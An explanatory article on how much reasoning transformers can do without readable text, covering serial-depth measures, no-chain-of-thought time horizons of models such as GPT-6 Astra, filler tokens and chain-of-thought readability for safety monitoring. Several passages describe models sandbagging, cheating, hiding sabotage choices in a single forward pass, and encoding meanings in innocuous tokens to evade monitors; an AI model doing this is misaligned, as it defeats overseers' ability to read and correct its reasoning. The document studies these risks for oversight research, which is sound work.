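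Passing on whole vectors avoids this weakness. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work had shown that such a model can match any deterministic chain-of-thought calculation in the same number of rounds, and can do strictly more when the number of rounds is logarithmic. In the cups example, ten loops could merge 1,024 instructions, because every loop updates the vectors at all positions. Ten written tokens from the invented model's vocabulary would convey at most 166 bits in total.

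All these theorems depend on idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, whereas real models use softmax. The constructions also slightly change the normalisation within each layer. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that later work has removed some of these restrictions. A 2026 result, for instance, shows that transformers with softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if their chain of thought can be as long as needed.

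A transformer's power also depends on its numerical precision. If its numbers have a fixed number of bits while the input keeps growing, a transformer without a chain of thought is limited to AC⁰, a class of circuits without majority gates. These circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The positive results establish only that suitable weights exist. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to relate these results to the models people train in practice.

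In the invented model, writing T tokens allows a chain of computation up to 48 × T layers long. Wang and colleagues point out that feeding the top-layer vector back along with the token doesn't change how this total grows, because every step still runs through the same stack. Feedback does change how much information each step can pass to the next.

### States that fit into a token and states that don't

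After any number of instructions, the five cups are in one of 120 arrangements. Specifying the arrangement takes log₂(120), or 6.9, bits, which fits easily into a token. Tirosh and colleagues, who use this task to test a model with latent feedback, give each arrangement a separate token. A model can write one such token per instruction, and each token contains all the information from earlier steps that the next step needs. Passing on the full hidden state of 65,536 bits would add nothing useful, so a narrow channel is enough to provide the depth that the task requires.

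A model can search many branches in fewer steps if it can keep track of several places at once. Suppose that one-way streets lead from A to B and from A to C. B leads only to D, which is a dead end. C leads to E, and E leads to F. The model has to find out whether F can be reached from A. If it can track a set of places, it reaches B and C in its first step, D and E in its second, and F in its third. If it has to write one place per step, it may pick B, go on to D, and then have to return for C, E and F, using five tokens. Listing every place it reaches also takes five. The gap widens quickly on larger maps. With 1,000 places, recording which ones the search has reached takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, or 1,000 bits. That requires at least 61 tokens even with perfect packing, and the record changes at every step.

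In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that passing vectors between steps makes such a search much shorter. Their two-layer transformer feeds its top-layer vector back as the next input, without sampling a token. This vector blends the embeddings of several places. At each step, attention picks out the streets that start from any place in the blend, and the model adds the places where those streets end. The search takes *D* steps, where *D* is the diameter of the graph, the greatest distance between any two connected places. The best known method for a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes ordinary tokens takes on the order of *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of places. On a map with 1,000 places and a diameter of 20, that means 20 steps compared with on the order of a million.

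The comparison is with the best known method, and Zhu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether fewer written steps would be enough. Tirosh and colleagues claim more than the proof shows when they write that following a single path "requires quadratically more steps".

The proof also assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to one another, so that the model can tell exactly which tokens a blend contains. This requires a vector with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, and the construction uses three blocks of this size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the hidden state would need more than 300,000 numbers instead of 4,096. In a vector of realistic size, the embeddings would overlap, and the model would have trouble telling which tokens a large blend contains.

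Zhu and colleagues found such blends in models they trained. A two-layer model that passed on vectors did better at the search than a 12-layer model that wrote tokens. They had trained the two-layer model only on the best route for each graph, yet its vectors came to represent several promising branches at once. This is good evidence that models can learn the method through training, at least for small models and artificial graphs.

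### How many tokens a search needs

Proving that written search must be long requires a lower bound on the number of tokens. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove such bounds for a simplified model of a transformer, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). They split the text in two at an arbitrary point. When the model computes the next token, the only information it can carry across the split is an *a*-bit summary of the first part, which can't depend on anything in the second, and up to *b* individual tokens from the first part, selected by attention. Computation within each part is otherwise unrestricted. A problem is BAPO-hard if no fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length.

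This limit applies to attention, even though attention gives the model access to gigabytes of information. Tomlinson and colleagues postulate that a transformer can accurately use only a little of that information for any one token. Their theorems follow from this postulate, so someone who thinks attention works better than this can reject them.

The definition helps to separate depth from bandwidth, because a task can need a lot of one and little of the other. The five cups are an easy problem under this definition, with *a* = 7 and *b* = 0, because the arrangement at the cut fits into seven bits and the second part can continue from there. Deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones is hard, because the second part needs a count that keeps growing. In circuit theory, the majority problem is the easier of the two. It takes a single gate in TC⁰, while the cups need a depth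 that grows with the input unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

Tomlinson and colleagues study three hard problems: the majority problem, triplet matching, and the search for a route through a graph. Triplet matching asks whether a list contains two numbers that, together with the last one, add up to a multiple of a given number. The researchers prove that the number of reasoning tokens needed is at least proportional to the length of the input for majority and triplet matching, and to the number of connections in the graph for the route search.

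The proof relies on the fact that a summary of *a* bits can take only 2 to the power of *a* values, so among any larger number of beginnings, at least two must have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues construct the beginnings so that attention always selects the same uninformative tokens, then choose an ending that gives two of them different correct answers. The model gets identical information in both cases, so it must answer one of them wrongly. To cover written reasoning, they also keep the information identical at every reasoning token, which is possible if there are few enough of these tokens.

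They also look for methods that come close to the lower limits. This requires restricting the model further, because with unlimited calculation on both sides of the cut, it could solve any problem if the input appeared twice. Under the stricter rules, triplet matching takes a number of tokens proportional to *n*, majority takes at most *n* log *n*, and the search takes at most the square of the number of places.

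Some hard problems need far less text. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list names another entry, and the model has to follow the trail. The number of tokens it needs depends on the length of the trail, not the size of the list. Following a trail of 12 entries through a list of 50,000 takes about a dozen tokens, since the model only has to keep track of its current entry.

In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input length on all three of the longer problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and results became much worse when the researchers set too small a reasoning budget. The theorems predict this, but the models often used far more tokens than the lower bounds require. A model that went through its input item by item, even when the problem didn't require it, would show the same linear growth.

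The lower limits also assume that the vocabulary doesn't grow with the length of the input, except where the input's own vocabulary does. If it did grow, a single token could hold the whole count in the majority problem. In the invented model, one token can represent any count up to almost 100,000, the length of its context. As with the cups, a theorem about ever longer inputs doesn't directly give a number for a particular model.

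### Filler tokens

A row of dots can't fully replace written reasoning, although it also gives the model extra tokens. Each dot adds a position that runs through all 48 layers, and later positions can read the results from the cache. But the dot that enters layer 1 is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it carries no upper-layer results back to the bottom. The longest chain of computation therefore stays at 48 layers, however many dots the model writes.

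Dots can still help with work the model can do in parallel. In triplet matching, the positions that hold the early numbers can't use the last number, because attention gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose 1,000 dots follow a list of 1,000 numbers. The first dot can look up the first number, work out which partner it would need, and check whether the list contains that partner. The second dot can do the same for the second number, and so on. One more position then checks whether any dot has found a match. This takes only a few layers, because no dot depends on another dot's result.

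With the five cups, dots would give the model more room to merge instructions but no more rounds of merging. Likewise, in theory, a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰, because TC⁰ already allows the number of gates to grow polynomially.

Li and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made chain-of-thought prompting widely known. Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write only dots before answering, using as many dots as a worked solution would have had tokens. The model did no better than when it answered immediately.

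A row of dots counts as filler only if the model has no choice about what it writes. If it can choose between a dot and a comma, each mark can convey one bit, which is all that Li and colleagues' circuit construction needs per token. A thousand such marks could in principle record a calculation of a thousand dependent steps, although a reader would see only punctuation.

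## Calculating and measuring how much a model can think between tokens

The invented model's 48 layers give only a rough idea of how much it can do before it has to produce a token. Layers are a poor unit for comparing models, because a layer in one design may perform far more operations in sequence than a layer in another, and a new design may have nothing that clearly counts as a layer. At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) developed a measure that counts single operations instead. Opaque serial depth, described in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, is the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no readable intermediate step.

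To count the operations, they describe a network as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so the circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Large sums need little depth because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, just as a forward pass can merge the cup instructions in pairs. Adding *n* numbers takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up, so adding 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds.

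### A network with a depth of nine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input number, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output number. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron has a single input, so it needs one multiplication and one ReLU. That makes 2 steps.
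- In the second hidden layer, each neuron has four inputs. The four multiplications happen at once (1 step), the sum takes two rounds, and the ReLU takes 1 step, which makes 4.
- The output needs one step of multiplication and two rounds of addition, which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations, but its longest chain of dependent operations is nine. With eight neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take one more round, and the depth would be 11. A third hidden layer of four neurons would bring it to 13. Widening a network therefore adds very little depth, while each new layer adds all of its own sequential steps.

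Many different circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. Finding that circuit is probably infeasible for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function, which gives an upper bound. They also limit the circuit's size. Without a limit, a giant table listing the correct output for every possible input would qualify as a circuit, and a model that reasoned for a very long time without writing anything could look shallower than it is.

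For a language model, the analyst counts the computation steps along a path and restarts the count at each step that people can read. If tokens are readable, the longest path without a readable step in an ordinary transformer is one forward pass. The bound on this path's length is highest at the end of the longest text the model can handle, because attention then sums over the most positions.

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect depth to matter for planning. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, a standard formal model of a series of choices with partly random outcomes. A computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, but no low-depth circuit can if widely believed conjectures hold. This suggests a model would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. Like the theorem about the five cups,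 however, the result concerns problems that grow without limit, so we can't use it to calculate how long a plan a particular model can make.

### The depth of Gemma 3

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of its layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. One such layer has a depth of 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network, 2 for adding the results to the residual stream, and 68 for four normalisations, which rescale the vector to keep its numbers in a suitable range.

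In the other four layers, attention covers the whole context of 32,768 tokens. Two sums over positions then take 15 rounds each instead of 9, which raises the depth of the layer to 181. Looking up the embedding takes 19 steps, and the last normalisation and the scores for the vocabulary take 29. The total is

22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 19 + 29 = 4,490

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for the rest of the family:

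| Model | Layers | Numbers per vector | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, and most of the added depth comes from having 2.4 times as many layers.

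Calculating by hand can take several hours, so they also published a program that does it in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high, because it takes the model's code as written and misses some shortcuts. For example, when the code adds a constant to a large sum, the program counts an extra step, even though the constant could have been one more term in the sum.

The program needs only the architecture, so a developer can use it before training a model. The paper applies it to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer. The result was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. The paper concludes that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, so the number of layers explains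 much of the difference.

### Which steps count as readable

Which steps count as readable affects the result far more than any of this arithmetic. If an analyst decided that people couldn't read Gemma 3 1B's chain of thought, a chain of 1,000 tokens would raise the bound from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave the decision to the analyst, but suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the reasoning from the step alone, or considering whether training pushed the step towards imitating human text.

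Sheffield and colleagues turn the criterion about training into a fixed rule. Their employer, Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published the first version on 10 September 2026. A step counts as readable text if it meets three conditions:

1. The model learned to produce the step's outputs by imitating material that people can understand. Text, code and images qualify, and so do other models' chains of thought.
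2. The step can output only tokens that got their meaning from this training. Vectors don't qualify, and neither do new tokens whose meaning the model works out for itself.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. A developer could, for instance, train a model to encode its hidden states as ordinary-looking sentences and decode them at the next step. These sentences would not count as readable.

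They add that training must not send gradients back through the tokens. The training program uses gradients to adjust each weight. If gradients could flow from a later forward pass through a token into an earlier pass, training could turn the token into whatever signal helps the later pass, regardless of what the word means to people.

All these conditions concern how the developer builds and trains the model, so someone can check them before training begins. But the measure doesn't capture how ordinary training changes the text. If rewards for correct answers led the invented model to use "+" for something unrelated to addition, its depth would stay the same. Sheffield and his co-authors considered requiring the chain of thought to remain legible. They decided against it, partly because developers might then train the model to make the text look like clean English, which could make it a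 less accurate record of the reasoning.

When a model meets the conditions, its opaque depth over a whole session equals that of one forward pass. This holds even if the model summarises its context in text, keeps written notes or exchanges messages with other models. Storing memories as vectors and reading them later would increase the depth.

### The depth of the invented model

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

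depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

The invented model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the first logarithm is 12. Its context of 100,000 tokens gives 16.6, which rounds up to 17. The depth is therefore

48 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 48 × 82 = 3,936

Of the 82 steps in a layer, 74 come from six large sums that have to happen in order. Three are sums over the 4,096 numbers in a vector and take 12 steps each. The sum over the inside of the feed-forward network, which the formula assumes to be four times as wide as the vector, takes 14. The sum over the 128 numbers that one attention head compares takes 7, and the sum over the 100,000 positions takes 17. Smaller operations add the other 8 steps.

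Doubling the width would add four steps per layer and raise the total depth by 5%. Doubling the context would add one step per layer, or about 1%. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth to 7,872.

If the model writes 100,000 tokens, it can perform up to 394 million operations in sequence, but never more than 3,936 without producing a token. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this desirable because the model can reason at length while the unreadable stretches of reasoning stay short.

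Fabien Roger defines text bottlenecks in terms of heavy operations, such as whole matrix multiplications, which are much larger than single operations. The invented model performs about six heavy operations per layer, or 288 in a forward pass, consistent with the estimate of at most 500 for current reasoning models. The limit of 10,000 in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* is counted in heavy operations, so a depth of more than 10,000 single operations doesn't exceed it.

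Even results in single operations aren't always comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, the count by hand is 4,490 and the program gives 5,728, but Sheffield and his co-authors get only 1,954 (1,976 with their approximate formula). They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several simple operations at once. They also pack two 16-bit numbers into one value and calculate most of the normalisation in parallel with other work. All three figures are valid upper bounds under their definition, so they recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

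### Depth in real models

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that writes out a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architecture of their leading models, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth.

Depth has grown slowly. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used for each token), so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. A widely used rule for efficient training is to increase active parameters in proportion to the square root of training computation, so depth should grow with the eighth root of that computation. Training computation for leading models has increased about fivefold a year. The eighth root of 5 is 1.22, so depth would increase by 22% a year and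 double every three to four years. Developers have instead given their models more serial computation by letting them write longer chains of thought. Running a model's layers twice per token could add as much serial computation as several years of growth in depth.

The measure can also overstate how much a model can think. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from China, is unusually deep for its size. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. But each run works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so Sheffield and his co-authors see no way for it to support dangerous reasoning and regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. Leaving the procedure out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because another long path runs beside it.

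Sheffield and his co-authors are less sure about Kimi-K3, another open model from China. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary of the text so far. These layers perform learned computation, and the extra depth worries them somewhat, though less than the same depth from additional layers would. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation on it.

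A model has the same depth with random weights as it does after training, so depth doesn't measure what the model has learned to do. A depth of 3,936 means the model can do at most 3,936 operations in a row, but one step of reasoning, such as recalling who sang a song, may take only a few operations or hundreds. To find out how much of its depth a model uses, researchers have to make it answer without writing anything first.

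### Measuring answers in human time

Researchers often measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so that they can compare very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould, Ward and colleagues, applied this unit to answers without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes that September's tests of the model on 37 of the group's benchmarks, which cover mathematics, abstract reasoning, puzzles, language, programming, hidden messages and the detection of sabotage. The answer is a single token in 31 of the benchmarks and something longer, such as a program, in the other six. Each token of a program becomes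 an input for the next, and a model can do some of its reasoning in the program itself, so only the single-token benchmarks come close to measuring one forward pass.

To suppress written reasoning, the researchers set Astra's reasoning effort to "low" and told it to give the answer as the first token, without planning or checking anything. Astra complied almost perfectly and produced no hidden reasoning tokens. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, they had used a different prompt and set reasoning effort to "none". They think the new prompt helped Astra answer without reasoning in text but doubt that it distorts the comparison. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-5.5 with the new prompt, so the change of prompt might account for part of the difference between the models.

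They estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance is one half. The researchers first correct the scores for lucky guesses and give every benchmark the same weight.

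GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. For Astra, the curve gave 2.5 hours on the single-token benchmarks, but the researchers don't believe this figure. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the collection had too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. The fitted *k* was only 0.276, so the curve was almost flat. Tasks would have to become 150 times as long for the chance of success to fall from 80% to 50%. Near the middle of such a curve, a score five percentage points higher doubles the horizon.

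They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. This steepened the curve (*k* = 0.554) and reduced the horizon to 18.7 minutes. The result depends on how many imaginary benchmarks they add and how long the tasks are. With three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate was 43 minutes. Across all the combinations they tried, it ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, the horizon was 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this discards Astra's best results. They conclude that the horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

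A reader of the post objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption that Astra would score zero on long tasks, and that the curve predicts otherwise. The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative when a model gets nearly everything right. They also pointed out that Astra already fails many puzzles that take people only minutes, so it would very likely fail longer versions too. This is a reasonable guess, but it means the headline figure depends partly on assumed results for tests that nobody has run.

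The 80% horizon is 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them. It hardly depends on them because enough real tasks are about that long. For an auditor who wants to know what Astra can do reliably without writing, these estimates are better supported than the 18.7-minute one.

### What improved between GPT-5.5 and Astra

The scores on individual benchmarks don't require a fitted curve. These are some of the results from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*:

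| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Predicting the results of test cases | 54% | 98% |
| Tower of London (planning moves) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Decoding hidden messages | 92% | 92% |

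Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. It showed clear gains on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as the lookup test, where it answered perfectly even when the chain had ten lookups.

If each lookup takes one layer, ten fit easily into the invented model's 48 layers, so they don't require an unusual architecture. GPT-5.5's depth is secret, but if it has nearly as many layers as large open models, it had enough for the whole chain and still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Training can therefore improve a model's unwritten reasoning a great deal without adding layers.

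Astra's depth may also have increased. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. The horizon rose from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes, a factor of 5 to 13. But the confidence intervals for the two models overlap and OpenAI hasn't published either architecture, so we can't tell from these figures how much a given amount of depth lengthens the horizon.

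Gould and colleagues had expected much slower progress. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026, and its median forecast was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If their estimate for Astra is about right, its horizon passed 7 minutes in September 2026 and may already have reached 30 minutes.

### Why the horizon differs between tasks

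Astra's horizon varies by a factor of more than 600 across the 16 benchmarks with usable estimates, from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. The median is about four minutes, though the post puts it at two to three. One of its authors would rather compare this median with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes than use the 2.5 hours from the pooled curve. That comparison would suggest almost no progress, but it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra has mastered.

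Part of the variation probably arises because the time a person takes on a task doesn't measure its serial depth. A person reads a long record line by line, so checking it can take hours. A transformer processes all the lines in parallel, and if each suspicious action is recognisable by itself, the model needs very few sequential steps to find them. A KenKen solver fills a grid with numbers that must satisfy arithmetic conditions, and each number restricts the next. A person may do this in under a minute, but spends much of that time on steps that depend on one another.

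An auditor who worries about unwritten planning should therefore look at the tasks most like planning. One is the Tower of London, which psychologists use to test how well people plan. The test-taker must find the moves that turn one arrangement of coloured balls on pegs into another. Astra's horizon on it was 17 seconds (interval 14 to 23 seconds), far below the overall estimate. Planning sabotage depends more on knowledge of people and computer systems than this puzzle does, so neither figure transfers directly.

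### Extra tokens in the prompt

A model's score without written reasoning also depends on how much text it can process before it answers. The researchers added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of some questions. On competition mathematics, adding 500 numbers raised Astra's score of 77.1% by 12.4 percentage points. Adding 1,000 raised it by 11.6 points, so the benefit had levelled off. On the hash benchmark, adding 1,000 numbers raised Astra's score of 20.4% by 4.5 points. But on the numeric version of a benchmark about strategic scheming, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points.

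Like the rows of dots, these numbers can only give the model more positions to work in parallel. The large improvement in mathematics suggests that Astra was limited by more than a lack of depth.

Earlier models couldn't benefit from filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but warns against assuming the same of larger models. Later work justified the warning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 solved multi-step problems while processing dots or counting sequences. When the researchers copied the key-value cache at the filler positions from one problem to another, the models' answers changed accordingly, so the models were storing results there. The researchers could also decode part of this hidden work.

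An auditor who tests a model only with short prompts may therefore underestimate how much reasoning it can do without writing it out. In use, a model often has thousands of tokens of instructions and documents in its context, and it might be able to use some of those positions in the same way.

### Right answers from memory

A correct answer doesn't always show that a model reasoned. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year and then recall the host. But it may also have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often in training that it gives the right answer without using any information about the Olympics. To prevent this, the researchers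 exclude questions whose person and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking questions that require combining two facts without written reasoning. For example, one could teach a model that an imaginary Mr Hale was born in Lisbon, then ask which river flows through his birthplace. The models could answer some questions like this, which combine an invented fact with ordinary knowledge, but they failed when both facts were invented.

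Lack of depth can't explain this failure, because the same models could do two steps when one of the facts was ordinary knowledge. Whether a model can use a fact in the middle of a forward pass apparently depends on how it stores the fact or how many contexts it has seen the fact in. A planner that relies on something it has only just learned might have similar trouble, though facts in the prompt may work differently from facts learned through extra training.

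### Whether the model tried

A low score without written reasoning may mean that the model can't solve the problem in one pass, or that the prompt didn't bring out its ability. Sheffield and colleagues consider this ambiguity the main weakness of such tests, because there is no agreed standard way to elicit a model's full ability. They also mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. A model trying to hide its ability to reason without readable steps would have a reason to sandbag on these tests in particular.

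An auditor can try to bring out more of a model's ability by training it on similar problems. If its score then rises from 30% to 80%, the training may have revealed an ability that was already there or taught the model something new. The higher score is still relevant to a safety assessment if the developer might later train the model in a similar way, but it could exaggerate the danger if the model will stay as it is.

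A model's depth doesn't depend on its effort on a task, and a developer can calculate it before training the model. But even if the developer knew that the depth was exactly 3,936 operations, they couldn't tell from that whether the model can use those operations for sudoku, long division or planning. Testing the model doesn't fully settle this either, because a model that fails a test might still pass with another prompt. Sheffield and his co-authors therefore recommend tracking depth alongside tests of unwritten reasoning and direct measurements of how readable the chain of thought is.

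## Checking whether the written reasoning can be read

A 10,000-token chain of thought from the invented model can hold up to 166,000 bits, in any code. The narrow channel forces the model to put intermediate results into those tokens, but it doesn't determine what the tokens mean. The model could write the product from the earlier example as "408", or it could write "parsley" and treat that word as 408 from then on. Either takes one token. If training has taught the early layers the code, the next forward pass can use "parsley" as well as it can use "408", but a person reading along could follow only "408".

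Korbak and colleagues expect that people can understand a model's written reasoning by default. Unlike a model's need to write out its reasoning, this readability depends on training, so a developer could lose it without changing the architecture.

### Where readability comes from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the tendency to use words as people do, which a model picks up from human text, a natural language prior. They expect people to understand an intermediate step if training pushed that step directly towards imitating human text or pleasing human readers, and if any other pressure on it was weak. They apply this test to six kinds of step, in roughly decreasing order of readability:

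| Intermediate step | What training pushes it towards |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought of a model trained on text, instructions and human ratings | Human text and human approval |
| Drafts of a text diffusion model | Human text |
| Chain of thought of a reasoning model | Human text, and later also correct answers |
| Blends of several likely tokens, passed on in place of one | Human text, because the training stays the same |
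| Vectors fed back as the next input | Possibly only correct answers |
| Other internal vectors, such as attention keys | Nothing that resembles human text |

Channels that can carry more information aren't always ranked as less readable. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors count a blend of tokens as readable even though it can hold far more information than a single token. They warn, however, that such a large state could be harder to use.

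Reasoning models come third because developers reward them for correct answers, which shifts their written reasoning towards whatever helps produce those answers. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors think this pressure is still much weaker than the influence of human text, but could overcome it if developers scale up this kind of training. The share of computation spent on the later stages of training has already grown. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, companies until recently spent about 100 times as much computation on the first stage as on everything after it, whereas xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts.

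Korbak and colleagues describe further ways that training can change the written reasoning. A developer may directly reward reasoning that is short or tidy. Rewarding only the answer may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both, and a model trained to write answers that please readers can start to write reasoning that pleases them too.

One way to test for meanings that people can't see is to replace a model's reasoning with paraphrases and check whether its performance falls. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors describe a 2025 experiment by Fabien Roger that did this. If a model used "parsley" to mean 408, for example, a paraphrase that said "a green herb" would lose the number. Unfamiliar wording can also lower scores when there is no hidden meaning, so Roger first gave the model a little training on the original and the paraphrased reasoning.

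A reader can understand each written step and still not know how the model got from one to the next. If a diffusion model writes "The answer is 8" in one draft and "The answer is 7" in the next, the reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

### Reasoning that must be written and reasoning that tends to be

Models that cheat on a task often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chain of thought. But the cheating may take so little reasoning that the model could have done it without writing anything, in which case a monitor catches it only because the model tends to write its reasoning down. Korbak and his co-authors point out that the usual tests of whether a chain of thought is faithful don't separate this propensity to reason in writing from the necessity of doing so.

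A model might skip steps it doesn't need to write if training penalizes length, or if it can detect that someone is reading. A model also needs to write fewer steps when it can do more in a single forward pass, as GPT-6 Astra apparently can compared with GPT-5.5, or when its designers add another route for information from the top layers to the bottom.

To test whether a model needs its written reasoning, researchers can pick tasks that it fails without a chain of thought, then instruct it to do them while hiding something from a monitor. Two 2025 studies cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this and found that models struggled to evade the monitor while still performing well. This is better evidence than a confession on an easy task, but the models had not been trained to evade monitors.

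A model also needs to write out its reasoning only for the hard part of a task. If planning a company's database migration takes 5,000 tokens, the model has to write out the plan, but the choice to leave a password unprotected might take only one forward pass. The text would then contain only competent engineering. A model might also deliberately conceal its reasoning in the text, though OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that current models are bad at controlling what they write there.

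### A code of 64 new tokens

A channel can carry less information than ordinary text and still be unreadable. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) describe a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 new tokens to the vocabulary of existing open models and had the models reason only in those tokens, using at most 128 per question. Each token holds at most 6 bits, so a chain holds at most 768 bits, about as much as 46 tokens from the invented model.

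The new tokens start with random embeddings, so they initially have no meaning. In the first stage of training, the model gets a question, a solution in words, a string of new tokens (random ones in the first round) and the answer. The new tokens' positions can attend to the written solution but the answer's positions can't, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the new tokens' positions. In the second stage, the model produces a string of new tokens from the question alone and trains on that string and the correct answer. After three rounds of both stages, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good responses.

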